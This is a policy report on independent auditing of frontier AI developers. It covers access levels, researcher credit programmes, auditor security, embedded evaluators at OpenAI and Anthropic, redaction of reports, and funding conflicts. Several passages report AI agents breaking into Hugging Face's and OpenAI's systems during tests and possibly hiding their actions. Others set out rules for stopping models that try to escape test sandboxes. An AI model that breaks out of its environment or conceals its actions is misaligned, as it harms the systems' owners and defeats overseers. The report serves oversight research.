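| Possible use | Minor updates, low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Very large jumps, or when the release depends on the result |

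AL1 is the lowest level, but it gives auditors much more than the ordinary customer access many of them get, which includes no helpful-only version and no way to switch off the filters. The week testers had with Sonnet 4.5 was also far short of 20 working days. Charnock and colleagues think developers could already offer AL2 without serious security risks.

The levels were designed to fit the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Its Appendix 3.4 treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. Where relevant, evaluators should also receive the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), training data, test sets and past results. Elsewhere, the Code calls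 for tests of whether safety measures hold up under attack. For monitoring after release, Measure 3.5 requires access to the model versions with the fewest safety measures, along with the models' written reasoning.

"Appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3, but the Code leaves room for other interpretations. If best practice depends on what developers generally accept, developers can keep the standard low by all offering little. The 20-day figure is more useful to an auditor in a negotiation because it doesn't depend on what other companies do.

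### Free credits and permission to test

Researchers without a special agreement can apply for free credits. The table compares the programmes described in OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program* and Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research*. Google's programme was still open in June 2026, according to a copy of its documentation from Tech Dev Notes (2026).

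| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Up to $1,000 | $1,000, rarely more | Not stated; includes higher rate limits |
| Who can apply | Researchers at academic or research organisations, and nonprofits that do research | AI safety and alignment researchers | Academic staff, PhD students and researchers at academic organisations |
| Models | Public models | Standard public models | Gemini models through the API |
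| Applications reviewed | Every three months | Every month | Every month |
| Main conditions | Credits expire after a year; usage policies apply | No unreleased models or fine-tuning; usage policy applies | Google can withdraw credits at its discretion |

A $1,000 grant would pay for 50 of the $20 attempts in the earlier example, or about 4,000 short chatbot tests at $0.24 each. OpenAI's median researcher uses more than that in half a day. The free credits that thieves took from METR were worth as much as 600 of these grants. The programmes suit a student with a small experiment, but even these small grants are hard to get. Anthropic sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week.

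They are also too slow for testing a new release. Someone who applied to OpenAI in early July would wait for the September review and then another four to six weeks for the credits. By then the developer might well have replaced the model.

OpenAI and Anthropic both apply their usual policies to researchers who hold these grants, so someone who studies how to get forbidden answers from a model can lose their account for doing it. OpenAI invites people to appeal if they think it has suspended them by mistake. Anthropic runs a bug bounty for people who try to defeat its safeguards, and its employees can request an exemption for a close collaborator. The exemption favours researchers who already know someone at the company.

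Developers limit which findings qualify for their bounties. OpenAI accepts a report that an attacker's text can hijack one of its AI agents only if the attack works at least half the time. An auditor would also want to know about an attack that works a tenth of the time, because a criminal can keep trying.

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) examined the policies of seven leading developers and found that none fully protected outside testers. It proposes a safe harbour, which is a promise not to ban or sue people who test in good faith. Many companies already make this promise to security researchers who study ordinary software, and in 2024 more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for the same. A safe harbour would cost developers little money, though they would have to tell honest testers from criminals posing as testers. Clear rules on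 registration and reporting would make that easier. For a small auditor that can't risk losing its account, a safe harbour could be worth more than another $1,000 of credits.

### What auditors must offer in return

Developers will share little with an auditor that can't keep secrets. OpenAI's testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and the clauses it has published treat testers' own results from unreleased models as OpenAI's confidential information, including results from a helpful-only version, which may never be released. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, but the published clauses require its written approval and don't limit its reasons for refusing.

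METR sorts its information into six confidentiality levels. At the most restricted level, only the researchers working on an evaluation know which unreleased model they are testing. Everyone uses an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when both people in a conversation know which model it is. New staff practise answering awkward questions. METR warns them not to bet on prediction markets about subjects they may have inside knowledge of, or to confirm that METR lacks access to something, since that would narrow down what it does have. Anything staff tell the public about a developer must also rest entirely on public information.

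By February 2026 METR also had physical security keys for logins, limits on which programs its computers could run, and a SOC 2 Type I report, in which an outside examiner confirms that an organisation's security controls were suitably designed on a single date. A Type II report, which METR did not mention having, also tests whether the controls work over several months.

METR's credits were stolen in March, after a researcher put an app for running AI agents on a personal cloud server (METR, 2026). AI had written most of the app, and a fault silently switched off its login check. An attacker found the server, asked an agent for its API key and got it. METR was slow to notice because its staff were used to enormous token use and frequent rate-limit errors. The credits were free, so there was no bill to alert them, and METR had no way to set a spending limit on the key. A developer that donates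 tokens should therefore include spending caps and alerts.

In May, attackers who seemed to want money, and possibly access to frontier models, began probing METR's public systems. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a tool for querying its database. A bug in the tool could have revealed unpublished results, including private-model results that METR had stored there by mistake. METR took the tool offline when it learned of the attacks, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An outside security researcher found the bug and received a bounty. METR found no sign that the attackers had exploited it. METR has since separated its public systems from its internal ones and hired a security lead.

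These incidents fit the risks listed in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written with support from Google for the British defence think tank RUSI. These include model theft, accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that continues after it should have ended. Hurel and colleagues assign some precautions to the developer and others to the auditor, which is sensible because an auditor can't set a spending limit that the developer's software doesn't offer.

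The break-ins by AI models during tests in the summer of 2026 led to further requirements. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company asks outside testers of unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to do the following:

- Run the tests in an isolated environment with no internet access by default, and check the isolation before every evaluation.
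- Have the model try to escape first, under close supervision, and fix whatever it finds.
- Confirm that every task is solvable, because a model facing an impossible task may look for a way round it.
- Tell the model what it must not do, instead of merely telling it that it has no internet access.
- Monitor the model as it works and stop any run that goes out of bounds.

Most of this is good practice, and Anthropic says it follows the same rules. The internet rule involves a trade-off between safety and realism. AISI had given models internet access so that the test would resemble a real attack, in which hackers can download tools. Under Anthropic's rules, a tester that wants to do this with an unreleased model has to work out with the company whether they can reliably stop a run that goes wrong. This gives the developer a say in how realistic the test can be.

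Security is a large fixed cost for a small auditor. An application security engineer at the bottom of METR's pay range costs about $426,000 a year with overhead, which is more than the cost of employing five specialists for an eight-week evaluation. A developer may also expect the auditor to carry insurance, as large companies commonly require of their suppliers. A policy can pay for investigating a break-in and for some legal claims, but $10 million of coverage would replace little of the loss if an auditor leaked a training method worth billions. Developers therefore have good reason to keep the most valuable material on their own machines.

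### Computing from other sources

Auditors can get computing from governments, cloud companies or their own servers. Governments run research clusters that scientists can apply to use. One of the largest is Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, which has more than 5,000 AI chips, about 200 times as many as an auditor needs to run a model with a trillion weights. Such clusters are cheap or free for those who qualify. But applicants usually have to propose a research project and wait for a decision, so the clusters are poorly suited to urgent tests.

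Cloud companies also donate computing. According to the grants site Granted AI, Google offers university staff and postdoctoral researchers up to $5,000 of cloud credits and PhD students up to $1,000 a year. At $3 an hour for each chip, $5,000 would pay for less than three days of running a trillion-weight model on 25 chips. Google takes six to eight weeks to decide, according to its *Application guidelines*. Nebius, another cloud company, bases the amount on the proposal.

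An auditor that owned its chips would not need anyone's approval to use them. If an eight-chip server costs $300,000, 32 chips cost $1.2 million. Renting them at $3 an hour each costs about $840,000 a year, so buying pays off after 17 months of constant use, not counting electricity and maintenance. An auditor that used them a quarter of the time would need nearly six years to break even, and by then the chips would be badly out of date. Renting makes more sense for most auditors, unless their data is too sensitive to put on someone else's machines.

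With any of these sources, an auditor can study models whose weights are public, such as gpt-oss, and can develop methods and build test environments before a developer grants access to anything else. But however much outside computing an auditor has, it can't run a closed model such as Claude Fable 5 without the developer's permission. In principle, a developer could load a closed model into a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. Charnock and colleagues think such tools still need to become more efficient and easier to use before auditors can rely on them at scale.

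Auditors have the fewest options if they lack a recognised institution or are in a country the developers don't serve. OpenAI and Google require an affiliation, and none of the three programmes accepts applicants from unsupported countries. Even a nonprofit auditor might not qualify for Google's programme, which is only for academic organisations. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations estimate that only 5 percent of Africa's AI specialists have enough computing power. African evaluators also pay for models in dollars, so their costs rise when the local currency falls.

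Adan and colleagues examined twelve evaluation projects concerning Africa from 2022 to 2025, and the roles of national institutes in three international testing exercises. In one exercise, staff at Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new tasks on fraud and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. They are listed as co-authors, but nothing in the published record indicates that they ran the models themselves. In the twelve projects, evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the computing, data or funding never had more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues count computing credits from a developer as only partial control, because the developer can withdraw them. A cash grant of the same value would be more secure, and the evaluator could spend it on whichever models or computers the test required.

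## Auditors who work inside the developer

Some evidence never leaves a developer's own systems, so an auditor may need access to those systems to examine it. An embedded auditor works inside the developer with access close to an employee's, but stays on another organisation's staff. Inspectors have long worked on site at banks, nuclear power stations and meat plants. The practice is new in AI, where *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first case to March 2026.

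### What the two sides have to agree

The auditor's employer pays the salary, and the developer supplies a desk, a laptop and logins. METR takes no fee for this work, while a commercial auditor would normally charge the developer. The contract has to cover what the auditor can see, who chooses the questions and what happens to the report.

Charnock and colleagues propose giving the auditor the same access as the developer's own risk assessors or its senior alignment researchers, who study how to make models behave as intended. The developer could refuse a further request only for a specific reason, which it would have to give the auditor. A fixed list of permitted records would be weaker, because nobody knows in advance which log will matter.

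A contract can also give the developer a veto over publication, a right to redact particular information from the report, or only a right to comment and suggest changes. But nearly everything an embedded auditor learns is non-public, so a developer that can redact anything non-public can remove most of a report's substance without a veto.

### METR at four companies

For its Frontier Risk Report, METR had access to the best internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the models' written reasoning, and information about how each company used the models internally. It wrote a private report for each company and then a public one covering all four. According to METR's summary in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could approve which non-public evidence went into the public report but had no editorial control. A company could therefore keep a fact out, but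 it couldn't rewrite the conclusion METR drew from that fact.

Anthropic went further than the other three. The METR researcher worked inside the company for three weeks in March, with access to internal systems. At METR's rate of about $10,000 a week for a specialist, that is about $30,000 of staff time, half the computing bill for the example evaluation described earlier.

METR concluded that regularly assessing a whole company was a much more promising way to study risks from misbehaving AI agents than the usual practice of assessing one model at its release. A standing arrangement would suit that approach, since the auditor would not have to renegotiate access every few months.

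### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI agreed on 29 July to an outside investigation. Three investigators started work at OpenAI's offices that evening. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, and worked under contract to METR.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of METR's access to OpenAI in unusual detail. The investigators planned to stay for two days and began with about 285 records of what individual agents had done, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They asked how OpenAI had put the records together and pointed out gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more. By the end they had spent six days on site, received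 about 1,300 records and had long conversations with nine OpenAI researchers. METR substantially revised its report after each return visit, so a two-day contract with no follow-up would have led to a worse report.

Neither the investigators nor OpenAI's own researchers could query the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. Giving an auditor the same access as employees does not help if the employees cannot use the model either. To test the model again, the investigators would have needed a clause requiring OpenAI to keep it available to them under secure conditions.

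Computing cost far more than the investigators' time on site. Three specialists for six days cost about $36,000 at METR's rates, less than a tenth of the value of the credits OpenAI donated. Many records were millions of tokens long, so the team had to have AI agents do most of the reading. OpenAI raised the rate limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. At the higher limit, the 1.8-billion-token test described earlier would take less than five minutes.

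Those AI agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the agents' analysis but could not rule them out. Where possible, an embedded auditor should be able to use another company's model to check at least a sample of the evidence, even though the developer will be reluctant to let confidential records reach a competitor.

The agreement covered seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The question was reasonable, though a "yes" would also move some of the blame from the model to the test. The agreement excluded questions about whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had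 arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well the company had investigated.

It also excluded everything after 13 July. Over the next six days, the agents compromised some of OpenAI's infrastructure. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's 37-page account, published on the same day as the investigators' 91-page report, also covered the days after the attack. METR did not see that account before publication and had no mandate to check it, so readers had only OpenAI's version of the later events.

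OpenAI let METR describe the scope and terms of the work but could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report included more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public report, and METR paraphrased some of the rest. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report.

### Accenture and METR at Anthropic

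In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators on a continuing basis. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised independent evaluators employee-like access too. According to Charnock and colleagues, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea without committing their companies to it.

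Anthropic announced its first partner for embedded evaluation on 18 September. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test Anthropic's models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic says embedded evaluators will be able to watch models develop during training, follow the decisions behind them and speak directly to employees. It acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it.

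Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, for a combined average of at least $400 million a year. If $400 million a year all went to specialists who cost as much as METR's, it would pay for about 770 of them, or 22 times METR's staff in August.

Faculty's parent company, Accenture, makes money from Claude. In a partnership that Anthropic announced in December 2025, Anthropic and Accenture formed a joint business group, planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude and launched a product to help large companies adopt Claude Code. If Faculty found a serious fault in Claude and published it, Accenture could lose sales.

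Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally, yet it lists Accenture, a commercial partner, as an evaluator. Accenture is a huge company with many other clients, so it could fairly argue that it doesn't depend on Anthropic, but the partnership still gives it a reason to prefer good news about Claude. The contract could reduce this conflict of interest by separating Faculty's evaluators from the Claude business, barring bonuses linked to Claude sales and requiring Accenture to publish what it earns from the partnership. An auditor with no commercial ties should also check some of the same work.

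METR's arrangement, which Anthropic announced on 15 October, does not have this problem. Anthropic gave six METR staff company equipment and workspace. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that their access to internal tools is nearly the same as that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Writing for the French technology site Clubic, Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

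Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Hugging Face's head of policy, Irene Solaiman, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access. But another team can't rerun a test that depends on one company's internal systems unless that company gives it access.

### What auditors can find from inside

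The best reason to let auditors work inside a developer is that some risks depend on how the company has set up its systems. During the March pilot at Anthropic, METR found a weakness that it called "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. A developer could build a copy of its systems for outside testers, but the developer's tools and permissions change constantly, and the testers would have to trust that the copy was accurate.

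On-site work can also be more secure. Remote access often means sending credentials over the internet, and thieves stole one of METR's keys in March. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank on site, its inspectors work in a lockable room and can read the relevant systems but not change them. An AI developer could give auditors the same arrangement and keep the model's weights on its own machines. This would particularly help small auditors, who struggle to pay for security good enough to hold the weights themselves.

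Auditors on site can ask the person who built a system how it works and compare the answer with what they see. They may also hear worries that staff have never raised with management. If an accident happens, they already know the systems and have legal agreements in place, whereas METR and OpenAI had to negotiate while OpenAI's own investigation was still under way.

Preparing for outside scrutiny can itself expose problems. Anthropic found three of the four break-ins by Claude mentioned earlier by scanning about 141,000 test records. In August, while assembling records for METR, its staff found a set that the scan had missed, which contained the fourth break-in, from January. This is good evidence for outside review in general, but weaker evidence for embedding auditors, since a remote auditor could have asked for the same records.

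The evidence from the two completed embedded assessments is also limited. Both were short, involved very few people and looked at a narrow range of activity. Neither compared an embedded team with an equally skilled outside team that had the same documents, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from working inside the developer.

### Who decides what the public can read

The developers' powers over METR's reports in 2026 varied a great deal, as the table shows.

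| METR's work | What METR could see | What the developer could do to the report |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Internal models and non-public information at four companies | Decide which non-public evidence appeared |
| OpenAI investigation, August | About 1,300 records; nine researchers | Redact non-public information, except the scope and terms |
| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto publication; redact any part |
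| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November | A private risk report and extensive other data | Redact non-public information, but not conceal that it had done so |
| Team inside Anthropic, from October | Nearly as much as Anthropic's own risk team | Require some redactions; no veto |

Only the review with the least access in the table was subject to a veto. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they had agreed to the veto before Anthropic announced its new approach. Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions. But even an unused veto can influence a reviewer, and readers would never learn of a review that a company had blocked.

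The November assessment was a harder test because METR and Anthropic partly disagreed. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, giving a central estimate just below two but saying the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

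In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish both this disagreement and the comparison with the private report, which is a point in favour of the new terms. Only someone with inside access could have made that comparison.

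Readers still can't check METR's reasoning because of the heavy redactions described earlier. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but warned that some redactions were difficult even to describe without revealing what they hid. It also acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes the redactions more serious because another expert might have read it differently.

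*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) gives the best argument for publishing more. Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, wrote it in a personal capacity. She argues that AI companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify, so outside investigators should mainly produce evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists could then judge how well the investigators had done their job, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly investigators. Rival developers could also copy safety methods that worked.

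Anthropic said it made its redactions to avoid helping other developers move faster. That aim is compatible with disclosing evidence about, say, a fault in a monitoring system. It conflicts with disclosing evidence about how much AI speeds up research, because details that prove the speed-up may also show competitors how to achieve it. A contract can't fully resolve this conflict, but it can limit redactions to defined kinds of secret, let the auditor say whether each one affects the conclusions, and send the full report to people who can act on it. Charnock and colleagues propose taking serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and eventually to government if those bodies fail to act.

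### Scope, dependence and familiarity

A developer that lets auditors in but chooses their questions can steer them away from its worst problem. To prevent this, the contract could let the auditor choose the questions, follow evidence beyond the original scope, and publish a list of requests the developer refused. It could also let the auditor start a new inquiry without notice, which is much easier for someone who already has a desk and a login. If OpenAI had agreed to these terms, METR could have followed the agents past 13 July.

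Even without fees, an embedded auditor depends on the developer's goodwill to be invited back. In a footnote to the OpenAI report, METR wrote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that it had worried about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It also edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI. METR stands by its conclusions, and it deserves credit for disclosing the pressure. A small firm that needed the contract would probably feel more pressure than METR, which was unpaid and has a strong reputation.

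It would help to set a minimum term and bar the developer from ending the arrangement because of a finding. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the auditor publishes, as a way to reassure nervous companies, but this would amount to a veto. If a developer insists on such a clause, the auditor should at least be free to announce that the developer withdrew and at what stage.

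Familiarity between auditors and the developer's staff may be the hardest problem to solve by contract. The Center for Democracy and Technology worries that evaluators and developers' staff share friends and assumptions, and auditors who work alongside the people they assess will make more friends among them. An auditing organization could move its people to a different company every year or so, but each replacement would need time to learn the new systems, and knowledge of those systems is the main advantage of embedding. It could instead keep part of the team outside the developer, and have these members, who had never met the developer's staff, challenge the findings before publication.

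A cooling-off period would address the temptation of a future job with the developer. US law makes certain senior bank examiners wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest a similar delay before an embedded auditor joins one of the developer's competitors, mainly to protect trade secrets. The delay should also cover jobs at the developer, to protect the auditor's independence. But it would make recruitment harder. If METR had to pay a departing specialist's $400,000 salary during a one-year wait, the cost of that person's last year would nearly double.

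Developers also worry that a court could order the release of an embedded auditor's notes, as one court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. As long as embedding is voluntary, companies can avoid this risk by refusing auditors, so it falls on the more careful ones. The contract can require the auditor to warn the developer of any legal demand for the notes and to ask the court to keep them confidential. Some developers may also want their lawyers to review the notes before they leave the building, but it would be better for a neutral third party to hold them, so that the company can't quietly remove awkward ones.

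Staffing will limit all of this. Charnock and colleagues want assessments to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every three months. A team of six METR specialists costs about $3.1 million a year including overhead, which donors can afford for one company. But putting a team that size at each of the six companies in the White House accord would take 36 people, more than METR's whole staff in August.

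## Fees, free tokens and conflicts of interest

Putting a six-person team inside each of those companies would cost about $19 million a year at METR's rates, and whoever pays may gain some influence over the findings. A conflict of interest is a financial or personal tie that gives an auditor a reason to prefer one finding. METR tries to avoid the most obvious conflict by refusing developers' money and relying on donations. Apollo Research asks developers to pay the market price and relies on rules about how they pay it. Both still depend on developers, METR for large amounts of free computing and Apollo for repeat business.

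### Three funding policies

METR says that independent funding lets it pursue the most promising research and helps keep that research accurate. Its donors include foundations, wealthy individuals, pooled charitable funds and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from its contract with the European AI Office. AI companies give it "significant free tokens", which it uses for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. It promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports on companies.

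Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) makes the case for fees. Apollo wants AI evaluation to become an established industry whose members earn a fair living from it, so it generally asks for fair market value, though it might accept a better arrangement if one emerged. It refuses work whose payment depends on the outcome, as well as grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone with a financial interest in an organisation is excluded from its evaluation.

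Apollo's ban on outcome-based fees prevents a developer from paying extra for a favorable report, but the developer can still hire a more lenient auditor next time.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress and builds benchmarks, mixes the two approaches. Most of its money comes from donors, but Epoch AI's *Funders* also lists work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Epoch tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants do, so that it doesn't subsidise its clients, and it spends any profit on its public research. Before taking on a project, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes.

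Epoch also invests some of its savings in AI and semiconductor shares. It reasons that gains would give it more to spend when its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge for a research group, but it would be a serious problem for an auditor, whose critical report could reduce the value of its own savings.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch developed with OpenAI's funding. When Epoch released it in November 2024, the best models solved less than 2 percent of the problems. In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's funding only after that announcement, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it.

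Critics objected to the secrecy and to OpenAI's access to most of the problems and their solutions. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of nonprofit work on AI risk, cites the 25 percent score in a call for proposals. It adds that OpenAI ran the test itself, with far more computing than earlier models had used, and had access to the benchmark.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied in January 2025 that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had barred it from revealing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement, and he said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch was withholding some material from OpenAI to check results independently.

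Outsiders can't verify a verbal agreement, so the material OpenAI had not seen was the better protection. When Epoch itself tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10 percent. This result is a reason to have somebody other than the developer run the test, though it doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. The released model differed from the one tested in December, and OpenAI had probably used more computing power in its own test.

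Epoch now promises to disclose "any research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry", which covers both earlier problems, the fee and OpenAI's access to solutions. OpenAI is still a client. In 2026 Epoch worked with OpenAI on an audit of FrontierMath's data, and separately evaluated a Google DeepMind system on the same benchmark. DeepMind could reasonably ask how much of the test its competitor had already seen. The fee would have done much less damage if Epoch had announced it at the start and kept the solutions to itself.

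### Are free tokens a form of payment?

Some critics think METR's refusal of cash means little. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that tokens are the main product AI companies sell, and that accepting millions of dollars' worth may be ethical but isn't independence. Gyges doesn't suggest that METR would resell the tokens, but any it would otherwise have bought still benefit it by leaving more of its donations for salaries.

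When a company gives an auditor free tokens to evaluate its unreleased model, the tokens are not much of a gift, because the auditor can't do the job without them and can't buy them elsewhere. But METR also uses free tokens for general research and engineering, and it disclosed in its earlier fundraising appeal that several companies gave it access even when it was not evaluating anything. METR would have to buy at least some of those tokens if the companies stopped giving them away, so they are much closer to payment.

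The amounts are large, as OpenAI's $400,000 donation and the $600,000 theft suggest. If METR's hypothetical staff of 40 bought $6 million of tokens a year, the lower of the earlier estimates, its $71 million would last about 2.6 years instead of 3.4. METR could afford to buy much of its research computing, but refusing free tokens would be much harder if its staff used as many as OpenAI's researchers do.

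Epoch has found one alternative. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving gave it $600,000 for computing, enough for 33 main runs of the $18,000 evaluation described earlier. Developers still get the money when Epoch buys their tokens, but a developer that dislikes a result can't take the budget away.

A company can withdraw free tokens more easily than most fees, since an auditor with a signed contract can usually demand payment for finished work. Losing access to unreleased models would be even worse for an auditor than losing free tokens. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) that companies give access voluntarily and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side". Chan thought this led to short testing periods and limited API access.

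A paid auditor has the same problem and also depends on developers' fees to pay its staff. Suppose an auditing firm employs 20 specialists at METR's rates, which costs $10.4 million a year, and six developers split the cost equally. If one leaves, the firm loses $1.7 million a year, enough to pay three of the specialists. METR could lose the same developer's cooperation without laying anyone off, and could still test the developer's public models and criticise the company.

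One advantage of fees is that a developer that has paid for eight weeks of work has some reason to supply the model on time, whereas a developer loses nothing by delaying a free audit. But a paying client can also argue about how much caution to pay for. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a well-known hacking test, built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal said that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Ten flaws would cost more than five METR specialists do for eight weeks. One frontier developer dismissed the concern and suggested letting its model search for new flaws on the open internet.

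METR has shown that an auditor can criticise a company that gives it tokens. In May 2026 it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating research and development. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from this was very low, but METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR considered the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the argument overlooked the danger from AI that greatly sped up AI research without fully automating it.

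METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence outside the report, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Anthropic planned to revise the report, so METR wrote a second review that took the expected changes into account. METR published both reviews and recommended the original, which kept its criticism visible.

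METR evidently kept its access after the review. It evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release in September, and in October Anthropic gave the METR team desks and laptops. However, METR and Anthropic agreed on the conclusion that mattered most to Anthropic, and METR is well enough known that a company would attract attention by shutting it out. The case is good evidence that free tokens don't necessarily lead to a favourable review, but it is weaker evidence about a small auditor that has just found a reason to stop a release.

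The companies could reduce the pressure by promising a fixed amount of evaluation computing for a fixed term, whatever the auditor finds. Each year, METR could publish the value, at list prices, of the tokens it gets from each company, with evaluation and general research shown separately. Readers could then judge the size of the gift.

### Do donors have conflicts too?

METR used to be open to donations from AI companies' employees, as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and employees as a group supplied less than half of its funding. It now refuses gifts "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The words "at the direction of" cover gifts made through charitable accounts that another organisation formally controls, which rich people often use.

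This rule may be costing METR a lot of money. Anthropic's employees held shares worth about $232 billion at its stock market listing, and many of them care about AI safety. If they gave METR a thousandth of that, the $232 million would be more than three times what METR raised in six months. METR was still right to change the policy, because under the old one, people whose wealth depended on Anthropic's share price could have provided nearly half of METR's budget.

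The new wording omits former employees and investors. Someone who left Anthropic last month with $10 million in shares has much the same financial interest as someone who stayed.

Gyges traces several links between METR's funding and Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's main funders have invested in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, Coefficient's former chief executive, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, funded the organisation that METR split from in 2023. More recently, METR received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR but admits having no proof.

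Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. He is also the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have led to donations to METR.

Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell, and a charity funded by their investors paid for the "independent" inspectors. The comparison is fair as far as appearances go, and industry money can affect results. A Cochrane review published in 2017 found that drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer were about 27 percent more likely than other studies to report favourable results. But those sponsors sold the product under study. A donor with shares in Anthropic has a less direct interest, and may have given money to METR because they fear what Anthropic is building.

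Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some of these donors have moved their investments into charitable vehicles. That removes the personal profit, but part of the conflict remains because a charity that holds Anthropic shares will have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

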